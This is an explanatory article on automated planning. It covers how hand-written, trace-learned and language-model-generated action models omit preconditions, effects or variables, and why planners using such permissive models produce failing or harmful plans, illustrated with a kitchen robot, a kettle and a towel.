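# Missing preconditions and effects in learned action models, and the unsafe plans that follow

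## What an action model says and what it can leave out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. The planner tests candidate sequences on an action model, a description of when each action is possible and what it changes, rather than in the real world. Engineers can write the model by hand, or a program can learn it from records of past activity, from the knowledge in a language model, or by training a neural network to predict what comes next.

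A model from any of these sources may omit a precondition that an action needs or an effect that it has. A plan is valid under a model if the model predicts that every step is possible and that the goal will be true after the last step. A model is permissive if some plans that are valid under it fail in reality or end differently than predicted. Omissions are a common reason that models are permissive.

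### States, actions and plans

The usual notation descends from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which described a problem solver for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its modern form is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which most general-purpose planners accept as input. A state is a set of facts, such as "the kettle is full" or "the towel is on the counter". A model's vocabulary is the set of facts available for building its states. An action has preconditions, which must hold for it to be carried out as described, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A conditional effect occurs only in some states. A goal lists what should hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds.

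*Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (2011) has a compact formal version. An action a is a pair (pre(a), E(a)), and each effect e in E(a) is a triple of sets (con(e), add(e), del(e)): the condition, the facts to add and the facts to delete. The action is applicable in state s if s contains all of pre(a). Every effect whose condition holds in s then occurs, and an unconditional effect is simply one whose condition is empty. If Add and Del collect everything that the occurring effects add and delete, the next state is

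s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

If an action both adds and deletes the same fact, PDDL applies the deletion first, so the fact ends up true. If an action's preconditions do not hold, its result is undefined, and the formalism does not describe what happens when a robot tries the action anyway.

Where outcomes are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP) instead. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the standard components: states, actions, an initial state, a reward for each state, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition model. The transition model T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Rewards replace the goal, and the plan becomes a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state. A STRIPS action is the special case in which T assigns probability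 1 to a single next state. An MDP usually has no separate preconditions. A failed attempt is one more possible outcome, often one that leaves the state unchanged.

### Why silence is a prediction

The formula for s′ carries over every fact outside Add and Del. Nilsson and Fikes chose this convention to avoid a difficulty in an earlier system by Green, which described actions in pure logic and needed explicit axioms for whatever an action did not affect. After each move of the robot, Green's system might have to prove that a box across the room was still in its place. McCarthy and Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. With M actions and N properties, a modeller needs almost M × N such axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Nilsson and Fikes proposed to name only the relations that an action affects and to "assume that the unnamed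 relations remain valid". They argued for this on grounds of search efficiency, which does not ensure that the person or algorithm producing the model has named every relation that changes.

The 1970 version also assumed less than current practice does. A STRIPS world model was a set of logical formulas, and the delete list removed formulas that could no longer be guaranteed true, so a deleted formula might become unknown rather than false. PDDL uses the closed-world assumption, restated in *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025), that a fact absent from a state is false. Under both conventions, a model predicts a definite value for every fact in its vocabulary after every action. If the entry for heating a kettle has no line about the burner, the model predicts that a cold burner stays cold. Nothing in the model distinguishes this prediction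 from one that somebody has checked.

The assumption usually works well, which is why philosophers and logicians speak of a "common sense law of inertia". Moving a chair does not change its color, unless it is moved into a pot of paint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* explains that in logics designed for such reasoning, inertia is a default that gives way when the theory contains a reason for change. The STRIPS rule, by contrast, gives way only to a listed effect. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, objected that some actions change a great many things. Detonating a bomb is the obvious example, and a house fire is another, so the assumption is probably weakest for some of the events that a planner most needs to foresee.

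### The kettle and the towel

Suppose a household robot has to produce hot water and clear a towel off the counter without starting a fire. It has four actions, and for the moment this listing counts as the whole truth about them:

```
fill-kettle
  effects:        kettle-full

heat-kettle
  preconditions:  kettle-full, not towel-on-burner
  effects:        water-hot, burner-hot

put-towel-on-burner
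  preconditions:  towel-on-counter
  effects:        towel-on-burner, not towel-on-counter
                  when burner-hot: fire

wait
  effects:        not burner-hot
```

In the action heat-kettle, the robot sets the kettle on the burner, boils the water, lifts the kettle off and turns the burner off. At the start, only towel-on-counter is true. The goal requires water-hot to be true and both towel-on-counter and fire to be false. The shortest plan that works is fill-kettle, heat-kettle, wait, put-towel-on-burner. The robot cannot move the towel to the burner first, because heat-kettle requires a free burner.

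Now take one thing out of the model at a time.

| What the model lacks | Shortest plan it licenses | Predicted end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition: kettle-full, for heat-kettle | heat-kettle, wait, put-towel-on-burner | Hot water, towel on a cold burner | The robot cannot carry out the first step |
| Effect: burner-hot, from heat-kettle | fill-kettle, heat-kettle, put-towel-on-burner | Hot water, towel on a cold burner | Fire |
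| Conditional effect: fire when burner-hot, from put-towel-on-burner | fill-kettle, heat-kettle, put-towel-on-burner | Hot water, towel on a hot burner, no fire | Fire |
| Variable: fire, missing from the vocabulary | fill-kettle, heat-kettle, put-towel-on-burner | Hot water, towel on a hot burner | Fire, which the model cannot represent |

If the stove has a sensor that keeps the burner off under an empty kettle, the missing precondition stops the robot immediately. Dropping a precondition can only add to the plans that a model allows, because every plan that was valid before is still valid.

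A missing effect can prevent the robot from finding a plan, or it can hide a danger in the plan it finds. If the model had lacked water-hot, the robot would have found no plan. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reports a real case of this kind from Boston, where seagulls standing in the road stopped self-driving cars because the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles the birds into leaving. The developers later added it. In the kitchen, though, an effect missing from one action's entry hides the danger of another action, put-towel-on-burner. The model still contains that action's rule about towels and hot burners, but the rule's condition never becomes true in the forecast.

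When the conditional effect is missing, the forecast at least contains a towel lying on a hot burner, and a person reading it might well object. The choice of language can also lead a modeller to omit this kind of effect. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (Hoffmann and Edelkamp, 2011) has a table of PDDL features in which the keyword "when", used for conditional effects, belongs to an optional extension, and a domain that declares no extensions gets only basic STRIPS additions and deletions. To express the effect in basic STRIPS, the modeller would have to think of splitting put-towel-on-burner into two actions, one for a hot burner and one for a cold one.

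The missing variable is the most fundamental omission. Without a fact for fire, no action can have fire as an effect, and the goal can't rule fire out. Rewriting the four actions in the same vocabulary doesn't fix this, so someone has to enlarge the vocabulary. Modellers typically pick a small set of features that they consider important, much as statisticians pick variables, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no systematic account in the AI literature of how to pick them well.

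An MDP can have the same gaps, but because the probabilities in T(s′|s,a) sum to 1 for each state and action, the probability of a missing outcome is spread over the others. Suppose a towel on a hot burner catches fire with probability 0.3. Finishing the job without a fire is worth 1, a fire is worth −100, each step subtracts 0.05, and there is no discounting. The true value of the three-step plan is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 − 0.15 = −29.45. A model that gives fire probability 0 puts the value at 0.85, just above the 0.80 of the four-step plan with the wait, so the planner takes the shorter plan. Planners will tend to select plans affected by such gaps, because omitting a bad outcome raises a plan's estimated value. If the vocabulary has no variable for fire, the same model state represents both a burning kitchen and one that isn't burning, and no choice of T over those states can distinguish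 them.

### Failure, harm and side effects

A plan merely fails when it doesn't reach its goal but causes no harm. The robot at the empty kettle has lost a little time, and it can look at the kitchen and plan again. A plan does harm when it causes something people would have wanted to prevent, and this can happen even when the plan reaches its goal. If the vocabulary has no term for fire, the robot can check only that the water is hot and the counter is clear, so it records the job as a success even if something is burning.

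The same missing precondition can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, under which the action goes ahead but has unusual effects. A stuck gripper is a strong qualification because the robot cannot move a block. An unstable tower is a weak one because the robot can stack the block on it, but the tower falls. An empty kettle is a strong qualification if the stove has a sensor that keeps the burner from lighting. Without the sensor it is a weak one, because the burner lights and the kettle boils dry.

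A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Many are trivial, like steam on a kitchen window. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify undesired side effects by several properties, including whether they prevent the agent from completing its task. Those that do are relatively easy to identify, but the others are typically hard to identify at design time and seem to be common. In one such case, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

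Things also change on their own, so a change that follows an action may not be caused by it. Krakovna and colleagues compare what follows from the agent's behavior with what would have followed from a baseline, such as doing nothing. If a person in the room eats a meal, the food would have gone anyway, so its loss is not a side effect of the robot's work. The comparison depends on when the baseline starts. In one of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind then knocks over a vase. If the baseline restarts at each step, then once the door is open the vase breaks in the baseline too, and the agent has no incentive to close the door behind it. If the baseline is an agent that never left the house, the broken vase counts as a side effect. The kitchen fire also needs a baseline that starts before the robot acts, because a towel may smolder for some minutes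 after the robot's last action.

Side effects can occur even when the model omits nothing. If the robot has the complete model but its goal mentions only hot water and a clear counter, the three-step plan still meets the goal, even though the model predicts the fire. The fault then lies in the goal. (*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) calls an action model "safe" if its predictions hold, so a plan made with a safe model can still cause harm.) Krakovna and colleagues address faulty goals by adding a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, so an agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every later task that involves the vase. But a better goal helps only with consequences that the model includes. If the model omits fire, a planner that uses it to compute this reward will predict that the towel stays intact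 and every future task remains achievable.

### Why some omission is inevitable

Nobody can list every precondition of an action. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy illustrated in *Circumscription* (1980) with a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list grows, anyone can still think of another requirement. A longer list also gives an agent more to check before it acts, and an agent that insisted on checking everything would never act. Thielscher discusses the stock example of a car that cannot be started with a potato in its tailpipe. If "no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, the agent would have to verify it before every trip, and the tailpipe could still become clogged while the agent walked round to the driver's door.

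McCarthy's answer was to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. This assumption works as a rule of inference in a river-crossing puzzle, which has no hidden bridges or leaks, but it is only a conjecture at a real river. A planner with a fixed action model always treats it as a rule of inference. McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would remove the difficulty, because people usually settle on the normal case before they set up a sample space in which a sea monster could have a probability. In MDP terms, the possibility of a sea monster is another missing variable.

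An action's effects are also hard to list completely, and the difficulty of accounting for the indirect ones is called the ramification problem. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard also moves the spoon resting in it. Other indirect effects depend on the state. Undoing one lock on a suitcase with two locks makes it spring open only if the other is already undone. A modeller can write general rules that imply such effects, for instance that the contents of a container move with it, but someone has to think of the rules, and they have exceptions. Even the kitchen listing, treated as complete so far, is incomplete. While the robot waits for the burner to cool, the water in the kettle cools too, but under the convention of inertia the model predicts that it stays hot.

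## Learning preconditions and effects from recorded executions

Many action models are learned from traces. A trace records one execution as an alternating sequence of states and actions, beginning with the starting state. It may come from a robot under a person's control, from an older program or from random trial runs. A learner is a program that takes a set of traces and returns preconditions and effects for every action in them. Even when each recorded state is complete and correct, the traces usually fit many different models. The learner must choose one, and how it chooses determines which preconditions and effects the model omits.

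### What complete traces prove

Each state lists false facts as well as true ones, and each entry, whether a fact or its negation (such as "not burner-hot"), is called a literal. The learner splits each trace into triples (s, a, s′) consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give three rules for interpreting a triple. A literal absent from s cannot be a precondition of the action, because the action was executed without it. A literal absent from s′ cannot be an effect, because the action would have made it true. A literal in s′ but not in s must be an effect, because in the STRIPS formalism only actions change the state.

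Applying the rules to every triple that contains a gives bounds on both sets. Stern and Juba, who credit earlier work by Wang and by Walsh and Littman, write them this way:

```
∅          ⊆  pre(a)  ⊆  ⋂ s
⋃ (s′ \ s)  ⊆  eff(a)  ⊆  ⋂ s′
```

The preconditions are a possibly empty subset of the facts that were true every time someone took the action. The effects include every fact that changed at least once and exclude any fact that was ever false after the action.

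Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a choice of preconditions and effects is consistent with traces of successful actions exactly when it lies within these bounds. They also prove that the lower bound on effects equals the upper bound on effects minus the upper bound on preconditions. So the effects that remain in doubt are exactly the literals that were true both before and after the action in every trace. These results assume deterministic actions without conditional effects, and a vocabulary that contains every relevant fact.

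### Three traces of the kettle

Suppose the household robot has three traces of heat-kettle, all recorded on mornings when someone had just fried eggs on the same burner. On the second morning the towel was in the wash, and on the third the water was still hot from an earlier boil. Any fact not listed in the table is false.

| | Before heat-kettle | After heat-kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | kettle-full, burner-hot, towel-on-counter | kettle-full, burner-hot, towel-on-counter, water-hot |
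| Trace 2 | kettle-full, burner-hot | kettle-full, burner-hot, water-hot |
| Trace 3 | kettle-full, burner-hot, towel-on-counter, water-hot | kettle-full, burner-hot, towel-on-counter, water-hot |

The bounds are then:

```
∅            ⊆  pre  ⊆  {kettle-full, burner-hot,
                         not towel-on-burner, not fire}

{water-hot}  ⊆  eff  ⊆  {water-hot, kettle-full, burner-hot,
                         not towel-on-burner, not fire}
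```

The variation between mornings shows that heat-kettle needs neither a towel on the counter nor cold water. Four literals remain undecided. Each could be a precondition, an effect, both or neither, so 4⁴ = 256 models of this action fit the traces. These include the true model, but also one in which the burner must already be hot and one in which heating a kettle is unrelated to the burner's temperature.

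A learner that chooses the shortest description returns a model with no preconditions and the single effect water-hot. If the task is to get hot water and a clear counter without a fire, this model allows heat-kettle followed by put-towel-on-burner. The kettle is empty at the start, so if the stove has a sensor, the first step fails. Aineto and Scala's rule for learning from such failures is that at least one of the undecided literals that were false at the time must be a precondition. The kettle was empty and the burner was cold, so the learner can infer that heat-kettle requires kettle-full or burner-hot, but not which.

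If the learner settles on kettle-full as the missing precondition, it corrects a real omission. The shortest plans now have three steps, and one of these plans (fill-kettle, heat-kettle, put-towel-on-burner) starts a fire. The failed attempt could not have prevented this, because an action that never took place has no resulting state. The learner can infer only preconditions from a failed attempt, not effects.

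### Where the omissions come from

There is good reason to prefer short models, because a learner that kept all four undecided literals as preconditions would rule out heating a kettle on a cold burner. SAM learning, the method of Juba and colleagues, accepts that restriction. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, make the preference explicit by lowering a hypothesis's prior probability with each condition it contains. But the preference comes from the designer, not the data. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, remark that all models consistent with the observations are arguably equally likely to be the real one.

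Traces that contain only successes can never prove that a precondition exists. Each success may rule out some candidates, but the lower bound on the set of preconditions remains empty. Most recorded activity probably contains only successes, since competent people rarely try actions that will fail, such as boiling an empty kettle. Aineto and Scala obtained failures by attempting random actions in simulated planning problems, and in a block-stacking domain they collected 882 failures alongside 66 successes. In a real kitchen, some random attempts would cause the damage that a planner should avoid. Success labels can also be misleading. On a stove without a sensor, heating an empty kettle is recorded as a success, and a learner that accepts this label will rule out kettle-full as a precondition.

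An effect doesn't show up in a trace when the fact was already true, as with the burner in the kettle traces. Stern and colleagues found a similar case when they tested four learners on 20 standard planning domains. In the Goldminer domain, an action can delete a fact that is not among its preconditions, so an execution that starts with the fact already false shows no change. One such deletion never appeared in the training traces. The learner OffLAM left it out, and every plan made with its model failed. Two other learners recorded the same literal as a precondition instead, and their plans worked.

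Some methods draw a firm conclusion from this gap in the evidence. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) extends the SIFT algorithm, which assumes that actions never add a fact that is already true or delete one that is already false. A learner that applied this assumption to the kettle would conclude that heat-kettle cannot heat the burner, because the burner was hot before every execution. Only the third trace would conflict with the assumption, because there the water was also hot beforehand.

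Sensor errors can make a strict learner permanently exclude a true precondition. If a camera once mistakes a full kettle for an empty one during a normal boil, kettle-full drops out of the intersection. Noise-tolerant learners avoid this by keeping hypotheses that contradict a few of the records, and by adding a condition only when enough records support it. However, they can also treat rare events as errors. Suppose the traces contain put-towel-on-burner forty times, once with a hot burner and a fire. If the learner tolerates 5 percent error, its model can leave out the fire and still fit the traces within that tolerance.

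Most learners lack conditional effects, and a strict learner without them finds no model for those forty records. Fire must be an effect to explain the one record in which it appeared, but the other thirty-nine records rule that out. Aineto and Scala take this outcome as a sign that either the data are noisy or the learner's language can't express the true model. The contradiction alone doesn't show which, and an engineer who assumes noise may well delete the only record of a fire.

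The bounds loosen further when the traces omit facts. Gösgens and colleagues mention one learner that can learn from records that name only some of the objects involved in an action. It cannot learn a precondition about an unnamed object unless that object also appears in the action's effects. For example, if heating a kettle requires an open gas valve, and the records name the kettle but not the valve, the learner will miss this precondition because heating the kettle doesn't change the valve.

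Nearly all learners also use a fixed vocabulary, so more traces cannot add a missing variable such as fire. Limits on what a learner can express have similar results. In Childsnack, another of the 20 domains, one precondition refers to a constant, which is a specific object named in the rules. Three of the four learners could not handle constants, and all the plans from their models failed.

SIFT invents its own facts because its input is sequences of actions without any states. It looks for facts that explain which actions can follow which, such as why a gripper must release one block before picking up another. A fact that never prevents a later action leaves no pattern in these sequences. Much harm is of this kind, such as a scorched counter, which doesn't prevent anyone from boiling another kettle.

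### From ARMS to NeSyAM

ARMS (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) treats learning as a weighted MAX-SAT problem. It generates weighted logical constraints on the unknown model and searches for the model that satisfies the greatest total weight. It may violate constraints with low weights, so it can leave out a precondition that has little evidence when better-supported constraints conflict with it. LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West) reads only sequences of actions, as SIFT does, and builds a small state machine for each kind of object. A kettle, for instance, might alternate between empty and full. Gösgens and colleagues describe LOCM as a heuristic whose scope is unclear. *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) introduced FAMA, which turns learning into a planning problem. An ordinary planner searches for steps that build an action model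 and then reproduce the traces with it, even when the traces show little of the states.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, September 2026) presents NeSyAM, which learns from images with parts missing. Its input is a series of images, the action that followed each one, and a full symbolic description of the final state. For each action and kind of fact, NeSyAM estimates the probabilities that the fact is a precondition that stays true, a precondition that the action deletes, a fact that the action adds, or not involved. It samples whole sequences of states that obey the STRIPS rules, compares them with the images and the final state, and adjusts the probabilities. The earlier system ROSAME-I interprets each image separately and then penalizes neighboring interpretations that are inconsistent. If something blocks the view in one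 image, ROSAME-I has only a poor guess for that moment, while NeSyAM can use the rest of the sequence.

The comparison used six domains: two versions of Blocks World, Gripper, Logistics, the Towers of Hanoi and the 8-Puzzle. The images were either complete, masked in random regions, or masked in the regions relevant to the action, but the first image and the final description were always complete. The reference models contain 191 pairings, of which 90 have a real role and 101 have none. The table shows how many pairings each system classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The figures for pairings with no role come from subtracting the real roles from the published totals.

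| Images | Real roles, of 90: NeSyAM | Real roles, of 90: ROSAME-I | Uninvolved, of 101: NeSyAM | Uninvolved, of 101: ROSAME-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Random masks | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Masks on the action | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM hardly ever misses a real precondition or effect. With complete images, when the number of blocks rose from five to eight, ROSAME-I went from getting all 18 real roles correct to about 8. NeSyAM still got all 18 correct but took nearly twice as long to train.

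NeSyAM also produces many false positives. Even with complete images, it gave a role to about 73 of the 101 uninvolved pairings. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to learning only from successful executions. If a fact was true before and after every execution, the record fits equally well whether the fact is a precondition or not involved. This is the same ambiguity as the hot burner in the kettle traces, and better perception doesn't remove it. A false precondition makes the model too restrictive, while a false effect can be as dangerous as a missing one, for instance if the model predicts that lifting the kettle cools the burner.

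NeSyAM can also make some of the omissions described above. It has a built-in rule that an action adds only facts that are false beforehand, so it would learn something wrong about the burner from the kettle traces. Its designers also supplied the vocabulary, and counting correct roles cannot show that a fact is missing from it.

### Measuring a learned model

Most researchers grade a learned model by comparing its entries with those of a correct reference model. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), a forerunner of FAMA, defines the two usual scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of learned entries that appear in the reference model, and recall is the share of the reference model's entries that the learner found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean.

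These scores are poor measures of safety because they penalize a missing precondition much like a superfluous one. The true preconditions of heat-kettle are kettle-full and not towel-on-burner. A model that lists only the second has precision 1 and recall 1/2, while a model that lists all four undecided literals from the traces has precision 1/2 and recall 1. Both have an F1 score of 2/3, but the first model leads the robot to heat an empty kettle, and the second makes it wait for a burner that is already hot. The scores also don't depend on what an entry describes, so omitting a fire lowers them no more than omitting a damp towel.

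These scores can also be low for a good model. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* acknowledges that a reformulated model may score low even though its behavior is the same. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) notes that an extra precondition lowers precision even if it never prevents the action from being used.

Behavior-based measures compare what two models predict instead of how they are written. Let app(a) be the test states in which action a is really possible, and app_M(a) those in which model M allows it. Then:

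```
precision = |app_M(a) ∩ app(a)| / |app_M(a)|
recall    = |app_M(a) ∩ app(a)| / |app(a)|
```

A missing precondition enlarges app_M(a) and can lower only precision, while a superfluous one shrinks it and mainly lowers recall. The effects on precision and recall are reversed when written entries are compared, so a high "recall" means opposite things in different papers. For the conservative learner in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), precision measured on app_M(a) is always 1. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) extends the idea to outcomes. For 1,500 test states, it counts the successor states that both the learned and true domains generate, and those that only one generates.

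Good predictions on test states don't guarantee good plans. In Goldminer, OffLAM's model scored 1.00 for precision and recall on both applicability and effects, but none of its plans worked. NOLAM, another of the four learners, had a precision of 0.36 on written preconditions in that domain, against 0.80 for OffLAM, yet its model solved every test problem. Stern and colleagues took their test states from runs planned with the correct model, plus some random actions. A planner using a learned model goes to other states, and it may favor those the model gets wrong if the errors make the goal look easier to reach.

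They therefore also ran a planner on each learned model and executed the plans. The solving ratio is the share of test problems for which the plan works. The false-plan ratio is the share for which the planner finds a plan that cannot be carried out or misses the goal. ROSAME, the version of ROSAME-I for symbolic traces, produced false plans in nine of the 20 domains, OffLAM in two and NOLAM in one. The documentation of AMLGym, the software for these tests, lists separate figures for false plans, problems the planner declares unsolvable and problems on which it runs out of time. Separate figures are useful because a permissive model tends to produce false plans, while an overly restrictive one tends to make solvable problems look unsolvable.

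Of these measures, the false-plan ratio comes closest to what a user of the model needs to know, but it counts only failures. A plan that reaches its goal counts as solved even if its side effects cause harm.

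## Action models written by language models

A learner could not discover from three traces of a kettle that boiling water heats the burner, because the burner was already hot in each trace. A language model can write an action model from a description, without any traces. Its training data probably included many mentions of hot burners, but it may still leave the burner out of the action model. The usual check is to run a planner on the action model, which exposes errors that make the goal unreachable but not errors that make it too easy to reach.

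### From a description to a tested model

A PDDL task has a domain file, which contains the vocabulary and the actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In a typical pipeline, a person describes the setting and the task in ordinary language, and a language model writes one or both files. A parser checks for grammatical errors, such as the use of a fact that the file never declares. A planner then searches for a plan. If either step fails, the error message goes into a new prompt and the language model revises its files. The loop ends when the planner finds a plan or the pipeline reaches its limit on rounds.

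Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, describe LLM-DMGR, a system that uses a language model to write action models. It takes a short description of the domain, the name and parameters of each action, and one practice problem. The descriptions mention how an action changes the state but do not list its preconditions and effects. The system first extracts simple relations from the text, such as (robot, at, room), and adds definitions from two lexical databases. The language model then writes one action at a time, reusing the facts it has already defined. After each action, a rule-based validator checks the syntax and a language model checks the meaning, with up to three attempts per action.

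Once all the actions are ready, the language model translates the practice problem into PDDL, and planners such as Fast Downward and FF try to solve it. The process ends when any planner finds a plan. If none does, two language-model agents analyze the planners' output and debate what to change, and a third combines their suggestions for the next draft. This repeats for at most three rounds.

| Check | Kind of error | Example |
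|---|---|---|
| Syntax of one action | Undeclared type, missing argument | "cargo" used as a type but never declared |
| Meaning of one action | Two names for one fact, arguments in the wrong order | tile-clear and tile-free |
| Whole model, by planners | Unsupported feature, search timeout, unreachable goal | An effect missing between two actions |

Only one listed error, the unreachable goal, concerns missing content, and the suggested remedy is to add facts or effects. The list has no entry for a missing precondition.

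Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten standard domains, with ten new problems in each. The share of problems solved rose from 0.53 for a single attempt to 0.95 for the full system with the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash, and from 0.71 to 0.93 with GPT-5-mini. Only Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects, stayed difficult, with scores of 0.47 and 0.33, and every competing method scored 0 there. But a problem counted as solved if the planner found a plan under the generated model, even if that plan would not work in the original domain.

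*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a language-model agent choose the order of its work. In up to 50 steps, the agent can edit the PDDL files, check their syntax and run the planner Fast Downward. If the task is unsolvable, the agent receives the number of reachable facts and the number of actions the planner discarded because their preconditions can never hold. The agent can also call a "PlanAgent", a language model that reads the original description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. For the final evaluation, Laule and colleagues execute each plan in a simulator whose rules PDDLCoder has no access to.

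### Why missing preconditions pass

Suppose a language model writes the kettle domain from a paragraph of text, and a loop without a PlanAgent tests the draft on the household robot's task of getting hot water and a clear counter without a fire. Each draft below contains one mistake.

| Mistake in the draft | What the planner finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle lacks the effect kettle-full | No plan | Revise |
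| heat-kettle lacks the effect water-hot | No plan | Revise |
| heat-kettle has an extra precondition, burner-hot | No plan | Revise |
| heat-kettle lacks the precondition kettle-full | A plan that heats an empty kettle | Accept |
| heat-kettle lacks the precondition not towel-on-burner | A plan that puts the towel on the burner before the kettle | Accept |
| heat-kettle lacks the effect burner-hot | A plan that starts a fire | Accept |
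| put-towel-on-burner lacks the conditional effect fire | A plan that starts a fire | Accept |

The loop accepts a draft if at least one plan is valid under it. A draft that passes would therefore also pass with any of its preconditions deleted. More practice problems of the same kind don't help catch missing preconditions. The loop would need tests that should fail, such as the plans in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) that must fail at a named step.

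A missing effect is noticed only if the goal or a later action requires it. In this task, the goal requires water-hot but nothing requires burner-hot, so leaving out burner-hot only removes an obstacle to planning.

Most people who ask for hot water don't mention fire, but a missing variable can go unnoticed even when they do. LLM-DMGR translates the practice problem using the facts in the generated domain, so if the domain has no fact for fire, the goal omits the request to avoid one. If the problem file were written in advance, the parser would at least report an undeclared fact.

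Revising an action model can also create an omission. When fill-kettle lacks the effect kettle-full, the planner reports that the goal is unreachable. The language model can add the effect, or it can delete kettle-full from the preconditions of heat-kettle. Both changes make the task solvable, but the second leads the robot to heat an empty kettle. A language model would probably make the right change for a kettle but might not for an unfamiliar machine.

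Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, reduce this risk by keeping the domain file fixed and letting the language model write only the problem file. In one of their examples, the problem file lacks a connection between two locations, so a delivery truck cannot move until the language model adds it. The planner would also use an added connection that doesn't exist in the real world.

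Laule and colleagues measured what each kind of feedback contributes by running PDDLCoder on 106 problems in three setups: with all its tools, without the PlanAgent, and with only the tools for writing and editing files.

| Feedback | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan that fails | Plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Parser and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Parser, planner and PlanAgent | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

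Feedback from the parser and planner cut the number of problems without a plan from 19 to 5. Of the 14 additional plans, 5 worked and 9 failed. Each configuration ran only once, so the exact split could change, but one would expect a split like this from a loop that stops as soon as a problem is solvable. Many of the failures came from a domain where a robot arm sorts rings on pegs. The drafts often let the arm take a ring from under another. With the PlanAgent, the success rate in this domain rose from 40 to 93 percent.

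*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) shows the same pattern. It defines a "solvability-faithfulness gap" as the share of outputs that a solver can solve minus the share that are also correct. When a Qwen language model revised its output using solver diagnostics, it produced more solvable tasks, but the share of correct ones remained much lower.

In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write 30 domains for drones. With their best method, a planner solved 95 percent of the problems. They then executed plans from the generated domains in the true domains, and plans from the true domains in the generated ones. The plans from the true domains succeeded more often. Permissive models would produce this result, because they accept correct plans but also accept plans that fail in the true domains.

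In LLM-DMGR's results, the planner solved every test problem in the Movie and Miconic domains even though the generated models were incomplete. The Movie models contained only 85 percent of the true effects, and the Miconic models generated with DeepSeek contained 93 percent of the true preconditions. Some of the omissions may be harmless, but the solving rate does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

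### Tests that can catch a permissive model

LLM-DMGR has no such test in its loop. Its check on meaning looks for duplicate facts and swapped arguments, not missing conditions. The coverage figures for Movie and Miconic reflect omissions, but computing them requires a correct reference model and two experts to confirm the matches. The figures are also not affected by invented entries. If a model wrongly lists hot water as an effect of filling the kettle, its coverage stays the same even though its plans fail.

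PDDLCoder's PlanAgent can test whether an action model is too permissive, since it might flag a plan that puts a towel on a burner right after the kettle comes off. How well this works depends on the language model. With Gemma 4 31b, which often missed faults in the plans it reviewed, 31 of the 106 test problems ended in a plan that failed, compared with 9 for DeepSeek. Because the PlanAgent reviews a particular plan, the action model may still allow a bad plan for the next task. The simulator used in the evaluation checks only that every step is possible and that the goal holds at the end, so it misses harmful side effects.

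Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, check plans in both directions, as in SPAR, and combine the results into one score:

```
score = ½ × (share of true plans valid in the generated domain
             + share of generated plans valid in the true domain)
```

A high first share and a low second share suggest a permissive model, but this score is computed only for the finished domain. During revision, one form of feedback tests whether known correct plans work in the draft. This test can't detect a missing precondition, because a missing precondition never makes a correct plan fail.

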